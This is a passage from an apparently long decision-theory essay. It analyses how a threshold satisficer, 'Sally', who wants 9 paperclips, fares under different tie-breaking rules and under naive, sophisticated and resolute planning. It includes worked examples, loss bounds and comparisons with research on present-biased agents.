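where f is an increasing function. If f(u) = u, this is the ordinary average. The more concave f is, the closer the result comes to the lowest value, and the more convex it is, the closer it comes to the highest. These extremes and the ordinary average correspond to the adverse, plan-favouring and random rules, if the agent applies the formula only to its acceptable options and plans on the best one. There are many possibilities in between. With f(u) = −1/u, Sally would value a choice between 9 and 10 at about 9.47, and the whole game at about 8.74.

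Ke calls a preference for avoiding such choices *unpredictability aversion* and measures it by the concavity of f. Sally might therefore value her game at 8.5 either because she knows that she always takes the first acceptable offer, or because she has no idea what she will do and is extremely averse to not knowing. In the second case, evidence about her past choices should change her valuation.

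If the agent assumes its later self will choose at random, the value of a game also depends on how the host presents the options. Suppose a win gives Sally a choice of 9, 10 or 11. If the host offers all three at once, she values the win at their average, 10, and the game at 9, which meets her target. If the host first asks whether she wants the 9 or something bigger, then offers the 10 or the 11, she values the second choice at 10.5. She therefore values the win at 9.75, the average of 9 and 10.5, and the game at only 8.875. In Ke's model, too, an option's weight depends on where it appears in the tree, and Ke compares this weight to a share of the agent's attention.

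### Is it reasonable to take the worse option?

Under the adverse rule, an agent knowingly takes 9 paperclips when it could just as easily take 10. Tenenbaum argues in *Acting and satisficing* that this sort of choice is irrational for a person. Someone selling a house may reasonably settle for $150,000, even if they could probably get more by waiting. But if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one would be irrational, other things being equal.

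Tenenbaum distinguishes two satisficing rules. The general rule allows people to choose any option above a certain level simply because it is good enough, whatever else is available. The restricted rule allows this only when something about the situation justifies it, such as time pressure or the difficulty of comparing the options. For example, a seller could be justified in accepting $150,000 to avoid the prolonged anxiety of holding out for a better price, but would have no such reason to choose the lower of two offers on the same sheet of paper. Tenenbaum finds the general rule extremely implausible.

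A threshold satisficer follows the general rule. Although the host offers Sally the 9 first, she is in a similar position to the seller with two written offers, because she knows she will get 10 for certain if she refuses the 9. Under the restricted rule, she could not take the 9, so she would take the 10 and the game would be worth 9.

These rules permit several options, but some satisficing rules require a particular one. Tenenbaum mentions a proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit to choose, roughly, the first option above the threshold. Sally would then have to take the 9 because the host offers it first, which the adverse rule also predicts.

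Sally was counting on the tenth paperclip before the toss, and the result means only that she no longer needs it to reach her target. A defender of the general rule might reply that she has no use for it, whereas the seller still wants the extra $10,000. But that would be true of an agent whose utility stops rising at 9, and the tenth paperclip was never worth anything to such an agent.

Some apparent satisficing is really maximising. As Tenenbaum explains, a seller who accepts a lower price may also value their time and peace of mind, so settling is the best choice overall. People may also settle because working out the best option would take too much effort, or because their preferences are imprecise. None of these reasons applies to Sally, who has a single goal, knows all the probabilities and can compare 9 with 10 without effort.

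Tenenbaum defends a form of satisficing that doesn't reduce to maximising, for long-term goals whose requirements are vague. Mary wants to run a marathon and also enjoys singing. At any moment she would rather sing for another second than train, and one second makes no real difference to her fitness. But if she always acts on that preference, she will never be ready for the race. Tenenbaum argues that it must be rational for her to train at times when she would rather sing, and that her conduct has to be judged over the whole period as well as moment by moment.

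This defence doesn't cover Sally, because her target is exact, but it still makes sense to judge her conduct over the whole game. The 9 is acceptable to her when she takes it, but if she expects to take it, the game falls short of her target. Her plan is also easier for her to carry out than Mary's is for Mary, who has to act against her preference at the time, while Sally only has to pick the right one of two prizes she finds equally acceptable.

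## When does the agent end up with a plan dominated by one it could have committed to?

Sally expects less than her target of 9 from her game if she breaks ties adversely (8.5) or at random (8.75). Suppose a second host offers her a different deal on the same coin before the toss, which pays 9.9 if she wins and 7.9 if she loses and leaves her no further choices.

```
■ ── offer ── ● ── win (½) ─────────────────── 9.9
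│             └─── lose (½) ────────────────── 7.9
└─── play ─── ● ── win (½) ─── ■ ── accept ─── 9
              │                └─── refuse ─── 10
              └─── lose (½) ────────────────── 8
```

The offer is worth ½ × 9.9 + ½ × 7.9 = 8.9. Neither the offer nor the game reaches her target, so she uses the fallback rule and takes the offer. But she could have played and refused the 9. That plan pays 10 if she wins and 8 if she loses, which is 0.1 more than the offer either way. It is worth 9, so it meets her target.

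Sally's calculations are correct. Given her forecast, the offer is her best available option, and without it she would have expected only 8.5 or 8.75. She does badly only compared with a plan she doesn't expect to follow.

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* presents this as the general drawback of sophisticated choice, in which the agent settles for a plan it will actually carry out, even if that plan looks dominated from the start. In Siniscalchi's example, an agent can take $0.9 million or draw one of 100 numbered balls. Eighty-nine pay $1 million. The other eleven lead to a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of those balls and nothing on the eleventh. At the start, the agent would like to commit to the certain million, which would guarantee it $1 million whichever ball it drew. But it knows it would choose the gamble if it got that far, so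 it takes the $0.9 million.

Sally's offer follows a similar construction by Gustafsson, who develops it further in the book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson's agent accepts a slightly worse version of a lottery because it foresees that if it kept the original, it would later swap one of the prizes and spoil the whole lottery. That agent will strictly prefer the option that ruins its plan, whereas Sally won't prefer the 9 to the 10. The offer tempts her only because she can't rely on herself to pick the 10.

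The offer is worse in every state only if both deals use the same coin. With separate coins, the offer might pay 9.9 when the game would have paid 8. It would still be a worse lottery, because for each of its prizes, the plan to refuse the 9 has a larger one that is equally likely.

### A loss that Sally doesn't mind

When every prize except the 9 is raised by 0.2, the game pays 8.2 if Sally loses and lets her choose between 9 and 10.2 if she wins. The offer pays 10.1 or 8.1. She expects the game to be worth 8.6 under the adverse rule or 8.9 under the random rule. The offer has an expected value of 9.1, so she takes it as the only option she expects to reach her target.

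The plan to play and refuse the 9 is again better by 0.1 however the coin lands. But it is worth 9.2, and Sally doesn't care about the difference between 9.2 and 9.1, so accepting the offer is a loss only by the standards of someone who wants more paperclips than she does.

Sally's choice can therefore be "dominated" in two senses. It is statewise dominated if some plan she could have committed to yields more in every state. She might also strictly prefer some plan she could have committed to, which makes her choice a loss by her own standard. Either can happen without the other.

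| What Sally takes | What she could have committed to | Is it worse in every state? | Does she prefer the committable plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 or 7.9, worth 8.9 | 10 or 8, worth 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 8.8 for certain | 10 or 8, worth 9 | No | Yes |
| 10.1 or 8.1, worth 9.1 | 10.2 or 8.2, worth 9.2 | Yes | No |
| 9.1 for certain | 10.2 or 8.2, worth 9.2 | No | No |

The certain 8.8 isn't statewise dominated by the plan she could have committed to, because it gives her more when the coin lands against her. A maximiser would count all four rows as losses.

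The offer of 10.1 or 8.1 reveals an oddity in Sally's preferences that has little to do with planning. One of Gustafsson's dominance principles applies when the prizes in two lotteries can be matched by probability. If no prize in the first lottery is worse than its counterpart in the second, and at least one is better, a rational agent prefers the first. Sally ranks 10.2 equal to 10.1 and 8.2 above 8.1, so she ought to prefer the plan worth 9.2. But she is indifferent, and would be even if the host showed her the two lotteries side by side. With the offer of 9.9 or 7.9, she does prefer the better plan, but her forecast stops her from choosing it.

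Sally may also come to care about the loss she didn't mind before the toss. If the coin lands against her, she is left with 8.1 when she could have had 8.2, and since both are below her target, she would rather have the 8.2. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes a similar result for people who give too much weight to the present. Their consistent plan can be worse than another plan according to every utility function they hold over their lives. Sally is in much the same position with either offer. She considers the committable plan at least as good as the offer before the toss and after a win, and strictly better after a loss.

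### The exact condition for a loss

The loss by the agent's own standard is min(t, V*) − min(t, W), where V* is the value of the best committable plan and W is the agent's forecast. W can't be greater than V*, because no way of behaving does better than the best plan. The loss is positive exactly when

W < min(t, V*).

The loss is positive exactly when the agent's expected value W is below both its target t and the best plan's expected value V*. If W is at least t, so is V*, and both terms in the loss equal t. If W equals V*, the two terms are equal. If W is below both t and V*, the second term is W and the first is larger.

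With the offer of 9.9 or 7.9, V* is 9 and W is 8.9, so Sally loses 0.1. With the offer of 10.1 or 8.1, V* is 9.2 and W is 9.1, which is above the target of 9, so she loses nothing. A loss can also occur when the target is out of reach. If Sally gets nothing for losing the toss and there is no side offer, V* is 5 and W is 4.5 under the adverse rule, so she falls half a paperclip short of the best she could do.

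The condition applies to the tree as seen from the start, and a loss that was absent then can appear later. Suppose a preliminary coin toss gives Sally 20 paperclips on tails and, on heads, a choice between the original game and the offer of 9.9 or 7.9. Before the toss, she expects ½ × 20 + ½ × 8.9 = 14.45, well above her target. If the coin lands heads, she is back in the position where she loses 0.1.

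Three things have to be true for the agent to make a loss by its own standard.

**No action available at the start is predicted to reach t.** If some were, the agent would consider only those, and W would be at least t. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* made the related point that a satisficer already over its threshold has no incentive to raise its expected utility by becoming a maximiser. Someone replied that a satisficer below its threshold could just make the same decisions as a maximiser, which isn't quite right when the agent has choices still to come. Faced with the offer of 9.9 or 7.9, Sally does pick the option with the highest predicted value, as a maximiser would. But a maximiser would expect to refuse the 9, so it would value the game at 9 and play.

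**Some later choice has acceptable options with different predicted values.** If the options that passed the test at each choice all had the same predicted value, the agent would always take an option with the highest predicted value, either because it passed or because the fallback rule selected it. A maximiser plans in the same way, so W would equal V*. The best plan must possibly lead to such a choice, but the agent may never face it. For example, when Sally takes the offer, she never has to choose between the 9 and the 10.

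**The tie rule doesn't favour a good enough plan.** An agent that breaks ties in favour of a plan worth at least t, or of the best plan available, loses nothing by its own standard, but it may still choose a statewise dominated plan. If Sally plans from the start to take the offer of 10.1 or 8.1, she will stick to that plan under a tie rule that favours it.

So whether the agent loses by its own standard depends on what it assumes about ties. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes dominance backward induction, a way of planning without such an assumption. The agent treats any choice its later self could rationally make as possible. It rules out an action X in favour of Y if every possible result of Y is at least as good as every possible result of X, and some possible result of Y is better than some possible result of X.

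In the original game, playing might be worth 8.5 or 9. The offer's 8.9 lies between the two, so this method lets Sally do either. In the game with the larger prizes, playing might be worth 8.6 or 9.2. The offer is worth 9.1, which to Sally is as good as 9.2 and better than 8.6, so the method rules out playing. She has to take the offer, which pays less in both states, though she gives up nothing that she cares about before the toss.

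The method never forces Sally into a loss by her own standard, because it doesn't rule out an action that might lead to something she strictly prefers. The book acknowledges that this kind of caution is less convincing when an agent is sure it won't make the bad choice. If Sally had always taken the larger prize in the past, she would have little reason to fear taking the 9.

### What Sally would pay to bind herself

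Suppose the host offers to bind Sally to refuse the 9, and charges a fee of c paperclips that she pays however the coin lands. The game is then worth 9 − c to her. She accepts if this is more than W, the value of playing without being bound, so the most she would pay is 9 − W.

| Tie rule | Value of playing unbound | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Random | 8.75 | 0.25 |
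| Plan-favouring | 9 | 0 |

She is indifferent at exactly these fees. Any fee takes her below her target, but under the adverse and random rules she is below it anyway, so she follows the fallback rule and gets as close to it as she can. The offer of 9.9 or 7.9 is this same deal with a fee of 0.1.

In general, an agent that expects less than t will pay up to V* − W to commit to the best plan. This can be more than its loss by its own standard, t − W. In the game with the larger prizes and no side offer, the adverse rule gives a W of 8.6. Sally's loss is 9 − 8.6 = 0.4, but she would pay up to 9.2 − 8.6 = 0.6 to avoid it. The extra 0.2 is how far the best plan exceeds her target, and she is willing to give that up.

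People pay for commitment too. Shefrin recalls Strotz's examples of insurance policies and Christmas clubs, savings schemes that are often hard to justify given their low returns. Savers give up interest to keep the money out of their own reach. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, says that people should want commitment if they face temptation, are certain about the future and are sophisticated. Sally faces no temptation, but she would still give up half a paperclip to stop herself from doing something that she will have no particular wish to do.

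Sally may also be able to get what she wants without giving anything up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses a person who keeps putting off saving for retirement and could join a scheme with a significant penalty for withdrawals. That penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the temptation to spend, whereas Sally's can be tiny. She can agree to give up 0.01 of a paperclip if she accepts the 9. Accepting will then leave her with 8.99, which fails the test, so she will refuse and never lose the 0.01. The game is therefore worth 9 under every tie rule.

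A penalty on an acceptable prize works if it is larger than the amount by which the prize exceeds the target. If the first prize were 9.6, Sally would need a penalty of more than 0.6, but she still wouldn't have to pay it. She would pay the host 0.5 only if she couldn't arrange such a penalty.

### What happens to the naive agent

A naive Sally turns down the offer of 9.9 or 7.9. She considers three plans, worth 8.9, 8.5 and 9. Only the last, which is to play and refuse the 9, reaches her target, so she adopts it. If she wins, she applies the test again and finds both prizes acceptable.

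| Tie rule | Naive Sally's average | Sophisticated Sally's average |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Random | 8.75 | 8.9 |
| Plan-favouring | 9 | 9 |

Under the adverse rule, naive Sally gets 9 if she wins and 8 if she loses. The plan she abandoned would have given her 10 or 8, so she does worse than it only when she wins. Sophisticated Sally gets 9.9 or 7.9, which is worse than that plan in both states, but she still gets 0.4 more on average than naive Sally. So an agent whose choice is statewise dominated wouldn't necessarily have done better without foresight.

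With the larger prizes, naive Sally finds both the offer and the plan to refuse the 9 acceptable, so she could choose either. If she takes the offer, she gets the same 9.1 as the sophisticated agent. If she plays, she may end up with an average of only 8.6. The sophisticated agent is guaranteed to meet her target, even though the offer she takes is worse in both states than a plan she could have committed to.

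The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case of John Broome's that resembles naive Sally's. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Neither obeying nor refusing is better than the other, but they aren't equally good, so Abraham can defensibly set out for the mountain. At its foot, he can just as defensibly turn back and save Isaac. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, so he would have done better not to set out. If he had foreseen that he would turn back, he could have stayed at home.

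Abraham's two options are incommensurable, whereas Sally regards 9 and 10 as equally good. The encyclopedia uses small improvements to tell these cases apart. If two options are equally good, slightly improving one should make it better than the other, but incommensurable options can stay unranked. Sally's ties don't fit this test, because if the host raises the 9 to 9.5, she is still indifferent between it and the 10. The small improvement doesn't settle her choice, just as it wouldn't settle Abraham's.

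When only one choice remains after the present one, foresight can't make a threshold satisficer worse off by its own standard. Naive and sophisticated agents with the same tie rule behave identically at that last choice, so each action available now is worth what the sophisticated agent predicts, for either agent. The sophisticated agent takes an action worth at least t if there is one, and otherwise takes the best available. The naive agent can't do better by that standard.

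With a longer series of choices, the naive agent can do better. Suppose Sally gets 8 if she loses a fair toss. If she wins, she can take a certain 9.5 or toss again. If she wins the second toss, she gets 12, and if she loses it, she chooses between 6 and 8. She breaks ties adversely, so if she is naive, she adopts the acceptable plan with the lowest expected value.

- **Sophisticated Sally** knows that she would take the 8 after losing the second toss, so she values that toss at ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10. Both options pass, and she takes the lower one, the 9.5. The whole game is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 9.5 = 8.75.
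- **Naive Sally** notices that she could toss again and plan to take the 6 if she loses. That plan is worth exactly 9, the lowest acceptable value, so she adopts it. If she does lose, neither 6 nor 8 reaches her target, and the fallback rule makes her take the 8. The second toss is therefore worth 10, and the whole game is worth 9.

Naive Sally meets her target because she fails to foresee that she will improve on her own plan.

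## How large can the loss be?

In every game so far, Sally has lost less than one paperclip by her own standard, which ignores anything above her target. But most of her prizes have been close to that target. With larger prizes, she can lose almost the whole target amount.

Suppose every outcome is worth between 0 and M paperclips, and the target t lies somewhere in between. Then W, the value that a sophisticated agent expects, is never less than a fixed fraction of V*, the value of the best plan it could have committed to:

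W ≥ (t/M) × V*.

If the target is 10 and the largest prize is 20, for example, the agent's expected value is at least half that of the best plan. This holds for every tie rule and for trees of any depth, as long as the agent takes the option with the highest expected value when none reaches the target.

### Why the floor holds

The proof works backward from the end of the tree, showing that if the inequality holds at every possible next point, it also holds at the current one.

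1. At a final outcome, the agent has nothing left to choose, so W equals V*. Outcomes are never negative and t/M is at most 1, so the inequality holds.
2. At a chance point, W is the weighted average of the branches' W values. V* is the same average of their V* values, because a plan can specify the best continuation for each branch separately. If the inequality holds on every branch, it holds for the averages.
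3. At a choice point where some action passes the test, every action the agent might take has a predicted value of at least t, so W is at least t. V* is at most M, so (t/M) × V* is at most t.
4. At a choice point where no action passes, the agent takes the one with the highest predicted value. One of the available actions begins the best plan, and its predicted value is at least t/M times V*. The action the agent takes is worth at least as much.

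The agent can pass up an action with a higher predicted value only in the third case, and there it still expects at least t. Greater depth therefore adds no further loss. If a bad choice later would bring an action's value below t, that action fails the test, and the agent takes it only if nothing better is available.

### The worst games

The floor also limits the loss by the agent's own standard, min(t, V*) − min(t, W), to t(1 − t/M). If V* is at most t, the loss is V* − W, which is at most V*(1 − t/M) and so at most t(1 − t/M). If V* is greater than t, then W is greater than t²/M, so the loss is less than t − t²/M = t(1 − t/M). For a given M, this limit is highest, at M/4, when the target t is half the largest prize M.

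A simple game reaches the limit. With probability t/M, the agent gets to choose between t and M, and otherwise it receives nothing. Planning to take M has an expected value of exactly t. Under the adverse tie rule, the agent takes t instead, so the game is worth only t²/M.

| Target | Largest prize | Chance of getting to choose | Best plan, V* | Adverse forecast, W | Loss | Share of target lost |
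|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 90% | 18 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 9 | 900 | 1% | 9 | 0.09 | 8.91 | 99% |

The smaller the target is relative to the largest prize, the larger the share of the target the agent can lose. An agent that wants 9 paperclips can reach its target with a plan that relies on a 1% chance of 900. But if that chance comes up, the agent can settle for 9, and the plan was only good enough because it counted on the other 891. This is awkward for the kind of satisficer in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, whose appeal is its modest target.

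Sally's original game, with prizes of 8, 9 and 10, is also a worst case. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome and from the target changes none of her choices, so the limit can be measured from the lowest outcome instead of from zero. Subtracting 8 gives her a target of 1 and a largest prize of 2. The limit is then 1 × (1 − ½) = ½, which is what she loses under the adverse rule.

Choosing at random among the prizes that meet the target may reduce the loss only slightly. In the game with a target of 10 and a largest prize of 20, choosing at random gives Sally an average of 15 after a win, so the game is worth 7.5 and she loses 2.5 instead of 5. But if the host offers ninety-nine prizes of 10 alongside the 20, her average after a win is only 10.1, so the game is worth 5.05 and she loses 4.95.

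### What removes the floor

The fourth step of the proof requires the agent to maximise when no option reaches its target, but agents in some published models of satisficing do something else. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, define "policy satisficing", in which an agent picks an action at random if none has an average reward above its aspiration level. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) mentions a model by Ariel Rubinstein in which the agent goes through a list and takes the last item if none is good enough.

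Suppose Sally can play her original game or leave with nothing, and expects to break ties adversely. The game is then worth 8.5 to her, so neither option reaches her threshold of 9, although she could have committed to a plan worth 9. Under the default rule she plays, and loses 0.5 compared with that plan. Under a random fallback rule she plays only half the time and expects 4.25, or 0.085 if there are ninety-nine ways to leave with nothing. Under Rubinstein's rule she gets nothing if leaving is last on the list.

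The agents that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi study can at least learn from random choice how much reward each action gives, but an unreachable target still harms their performance. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, an agent whose satisfaction level is too high never stops exploring, and in simulations the agent did better when it adjusted the level to fit the evidence.

A fallback rule that is only slightly lax can also cause a large loss, because its errors compound. Suppose that when nothing reaches her target, Sally settles for any option worth at least 90% of the best one. The host promises her 8.9 at the end of a series of ten choices. At each choice she can stop and take 90% of what she expects to get by going on. At the tenth she would stop for 8.01. Knowing this, she would stop at the ninth for about 7.21, and so on back to the first, where she stops for about 3.10.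 Under the default rule, she would have continued to the end and received 8.9.

The floor also depends on M. If prizes have no upper limit, the agent can lose almost all of its target. Suppose Sally accepts a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, but can choose 9 paperclips instead if she wins. If she would take the 9, the gamble's expected value is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ paperclips instead of 10.

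She can lose more than t only if some outcomes are negative. Suppose she has to give up 91 paperclips if she loses a fair coin toss and can choose between gaining 9 and 109 if she wins. The best plan is to take the 109, which gives the game an expected value of 9. If she takes the 9 instead, the expected value is −41, so she loses 50.

### When a better-behaved later self lowers the total

The floor limits the damage from bad tie-breaking, but better tie-breaking doesn't always help. Suppose Sally, whose target is 9, can take a guaranteed 12 or gamble on a fair coin flip. If the coin lands heads, she chooses between 9 and 9.4. If it lands tails, she gets 8.8.

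If she expects to take the 9 after heads, the game is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 8.8 = 8.9. This is below the threshold, so she takes the 12. If she expects to choose at random after heads, that choice is worth 9.2 on average and the game is worth exactly 9. The game now meets the threshold, and she has no preference between it and the 12. She again chooses at random, so her expected payoff is (9 + 12)/2 = 10.5.

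The effect would be much the same if her later self always took the 9.4. The game would be worth 9.1 and would still tie with the 12, so she would expect 10.55. The better choice after heads adds at most 0.2 to the game's value, but it also makes the game an acceptable alternative to the 12, which is much better.

Sally doesn't mind yet, because 10.5 is above her target. She does mind if she has to win an earlier toss to reach this choice and gets 6 if she loses it. The best plan is still to take the 12, and it is now worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9. She expects 9 under the adverse rule, but only ½ × 6 + ½ × 10.5 = 8.25 under the random rule.

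### Measuring the loss against the best plan

A maximiser would measure Sally's loss as V* − W, which counts value above her target. This loss can be arbitrarily large if prizes can be. If she is offered a choice between 9 paperclips and a million, she may take the 9 and give up 999,991.

But she can do that with a single choice. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, the floor implies that V* − W is at most M − t, and she can lose that much by choosing t over M. That choice also brings W/V* down to its minimum, t/M. The worst sequence of choices is therefore no worse than the worst single choice by a maximiser's measure. By Sally's own standard, she loses nothing in a single choice, and the whole loss comes from having more choices to make later.

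Research on learning agents uses two similar measures, both described in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. Ordinary regret adds up how far each chosen action falls short of the best one. S-regret, which Michel and Ortner proposed, counts only how far rewards fall short of the satisfaction level. Loss by the agent's own standard is closer to S-regret, but it excludes any shortfall that no plan could avoid. If Sally's satisfaction level is 9 and the best plan is worth 5, following that plan gives a loss of 0 by her own standard but an S-regret of 4. When the satisfaction level is unreachable, S-regret keeps growing whatever the agent does, which is one reason the paper relies on ordinary regret.

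Tamatsukuri and Takahashi show that their satisficing method can keep even ordinary regret below a fixed limit, however long the agent keeps choosing. The argument uses some approximations, which they check by simulation. It also requires an aspiration level halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions, so that only the best action is good enough.

### Worst cases for agents with present bias

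Computer scientists have worked out similar limits for agents with present bias, which give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a network of states joined by steps, each with a cost. The agent has to get from the start to the finish. At each state, it sees the next step as b times as costly as it really is, where b is greater than 1, but judges the cost of later steps correctly. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to study how a fully informed principal could steer such an agent through a set of critical tasks without making it give up.

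*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) compares naive and sophisticated agents. In one example, an agent can finish a job on Thursday, Friday or Saturday, and the cost rises each day. Suppose the cost is 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and the present-bias parameter b is 2.

On Thursday, doing the job at once feels like a cost of 2. The naive agent expects to do it on Friday at a cost of 1.5, so it waits. On Friday, the cost of 1.5 feels like 3, so it waits again and incurs a cost of 2.25. The sophisticated agent foresees that waiting would lead to a cost of 2.25, which is more than 2, so it does the job on Thursday.

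If the cost keeps rising by half each day, a naive agent that puts the job off ten times incurs about 58 times the original cost. Kleinberg and Oren show that the ratio of the agent's cost to the minimum can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and that any network where it does must contain a large copy of this procrastination pattern. The loss also depends on the kind of task. In *Present-Biased Optimization*, Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2020) consider the task of picking a set of items, such as books that together cover a syllabus. A naive agent that starts with the easiest book and underrates the effort of reading the others can still choose badly, but if it reads k books, its total cost is at most k times the minimum.

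A sophisticated agent never pays more than b times the minimum, however large the network. The proof also works backward:

1. Assume the limit holds at every state the agent could reach next.
2. The agent's chosen step seems no worse to it than the first step of the cheapest route. So b times the cost of the chosen step, plus everything it will pay afterward, is at most b times the cost of the cheapest route's first step, plus everything it would pay after that.
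3. By assumption, that last amount is at most b times the minimum cost of finishing from there. The whole right-hand side is therefore at most b times the cost of the cheapest route.
4. What the agent really pays is no more than the left-hand side, because b is greater than 1.

Foresight protects a threshold satisficer in a similar way. Suppose the target is 10 and the largest prize is 20. In Game 1, Sally gets nothing if she loses a fair toss and chooses between 10 and 20 if she wins. Game 2 is the same except that the winner chooses between 20 and playing Game 1. In Game 3, the winner chooses between 20 and playing Game 2, and so on. The best plan in every game is to take the 20 if she wins the first toss, and this plan has an expected value of 10.

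| Game | Naive Sally's average | Sophisticated Sally's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 10 |

When several options are good enough, both agents take the worst one. After winning the toss in Game 2, naive Sally thinks Game 1 is worth 10, because she could plan to take the 20 there. That is good enough for her, so she plays Game 1 and takes the 10 if she wins again. Each extra level halves her average. Sophisticated Sally knows that Game 1 is worth only 5 to her, so she rejects it and takes the 20. This makes Game 2 worth 10, which is good enough for her to accept it in Game 3, but her average never falls below 5.

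Foresight doesn't always help, even for present-biased agents. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a sophisticated agent can pay nearly b times as much as a naive one. With b = 2, suppose one route costs 100 now and then either 1 at the next step or 1.9 later. The other costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent takes the first route, which seems to cost 2 × 100 + 1 = 201. It then puts off the payment of 1 and pays 101.9 in total. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so the first route seems to cost 201.9, and it takes the second and pays 201.8.

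### When the agent collects rewards

The order reverses when present-biased agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs. Suppose an agent with b = 2 can stop at any of five points, with rewards of 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and about 5.06.

At the fourth point, the immediate 3.375 feels like 6.75, so the agent would take it instead of waiting for 5.06. A sophisticated agent foresees this at the third point, where 2.25 feels like 4.5, so it would take the 2.25 instead of waiting for 3.375. The same reasoning applies at the second and first points, so it stops at the first point with 1. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait for 5.06 until it reaches the fourth point, where it takes 3.375.

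As the number of points grows, the sophisticated agent's share of the best reward becomes exponentially small, while a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of it. The sophisticated agent could do much better by removing an option in advance. If the 3.375 option were gone, for example, it would wait for the full 5.06. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in any network, removing a small fraction of the steps is enough to keep the agent's share from becoming exponentially small.

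| Agent | Worst case if naive | Worst case if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, paying costs | Exponentially many times the minimum | b times the minimum |
| Present-biased, collecting rewards | 1/b of the best | An exponentially small share of the best |
| Threshold satisficer, outcomes from 0 to M | An exponentially small share of the best | t/M of the best |

A threshold satisficer also collects rewards, but its planning doesn't unravel in this way. With a target of 3, it would refuse the 1, the 1.5 and the 2.25 because it knows that waiting will get it at least 3.375. It gives up a better option only for one that reaches its target, so the unraveling can't take it below 3. The present-biased agent strictly prefers the immediate reward at each point, so each self expects less from waiting than the next one does. The lax fallback rule had no lower limit either, because it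 accepted 90% of the best option at each step.

The networks in these papers also contain no chance events. Without chance, a threshold satisficer loses nothing by its own standard, whether it is naive or sophisticated. If some sequence of steps leads to an outcome worth at least t, the agent takes only steps that keep such an outcome within reach. If no sequence does, it heads for the best available outcome. Sally's losses require a chance branch that gives her a reason to want more than 9 and that can later be ruled out. Present bias can cause losses without chance events, because the agent's view of a cost changes as soon as it has to incur it.

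### Wrong forecasts

People may know that they are biased but misjudge by how much. Kleinberg and colleagues find that an agent that overestimates its bias, taking it to be b′ instead of b, has a total cost of at most b′ times the minimum. If the agent underestimates its bias, the cost can be exponentially larger than the minimum, as it can for a naive agent.

The same asymmetry holds for the satisficer. Suppose Sally expects to break every tie adversely but in fact breaks ties some other way. When several actions are acceptable, she planned on the one with the lowest predicted value, so the one she takes has a predicted value at least that high. By backward induction, she does at least as well as she predicted, and the floor still holds. If she expects to follow the best plan but breaks ties adversely, she behaves like naive Sally in the numbered games, and her average can shrink toward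 zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where a larger reward deters a sophisticated agent. With b = 2, the agent first spends 3 units of effort, then either spends another 3 to finish or postpones finishing and spends 5 later.

- For a reward of 9, it knows it would give up if it put off the second payment, because 5 would feel like 10 when the time came. It will therefore pay the 3, so the whole task feels like a cost of 6 + 3 = 9, and it starts.
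- For a reward of 10, it would be willing to pay the 5 later. Halfway through, that seems better than an immediate 3, which feels like 6. The whole task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, so it doesn't start.
- For a reward of 11, it starts, and pays 8 in all instead of 6.

The larger reward makes a worse later choice possible, much as better tie-breaking gave Sally an acceptable alternative to her 12.

Present-biased agents also sometimes face ties. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) describes Bob, who has to write reviews that take 6 hours and who counts later hours as half. Each day from Monday to Thursday, he can write the reviews or spend 3 hours on a distraction. Writing them today feels like 6 hours, and so does being distracted today and writing them tomorrow, since 3 + ½ × 6 = 6. He spends between 6 and 18 hours in total, depending on how he breaks these ties.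 If he tosses a coin each day, he spends about 8.8 hours on average.

In larger networks, the gap between the best and worst ways of breaking ties can grow exponentially, so Dementiev and colleagues propose assigning probabilities to the tied options. Sally faces ties far more often than Bob does, but if her prizes lie between 0 and M, changing her tie rule changes her loss, measured by her own standard, by at most M/4.

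## Does resolute choice do better?

A sophisticated satisficer can miss its target because it expects to apply the threshold again later, whereas a resolute one applies it only once, when it adopts its plan. In Sally's original game, where a win lets her choose between 9 and 10, she reaches her target only if she plans to take the 10. Resolute Sally adopts that plan and follows it, so she averages 9.

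### What a resolute agent gives up

McClennen developed resolute choice for agents whose preferences violate the independence axiom, as Sally's do. In *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he shows that if such an agent's choices meet three conditions it might want to satisfy, it will abandon its own plan in at least one decision tree.

One of these conditions is separability, which requires the agent to ignore any branch that can no longer happen. Bradley and Stefánsson call much the same assumption Consequentialism. Another condition is that the agent chooses in a decision tree as it would from a list of complete plans.

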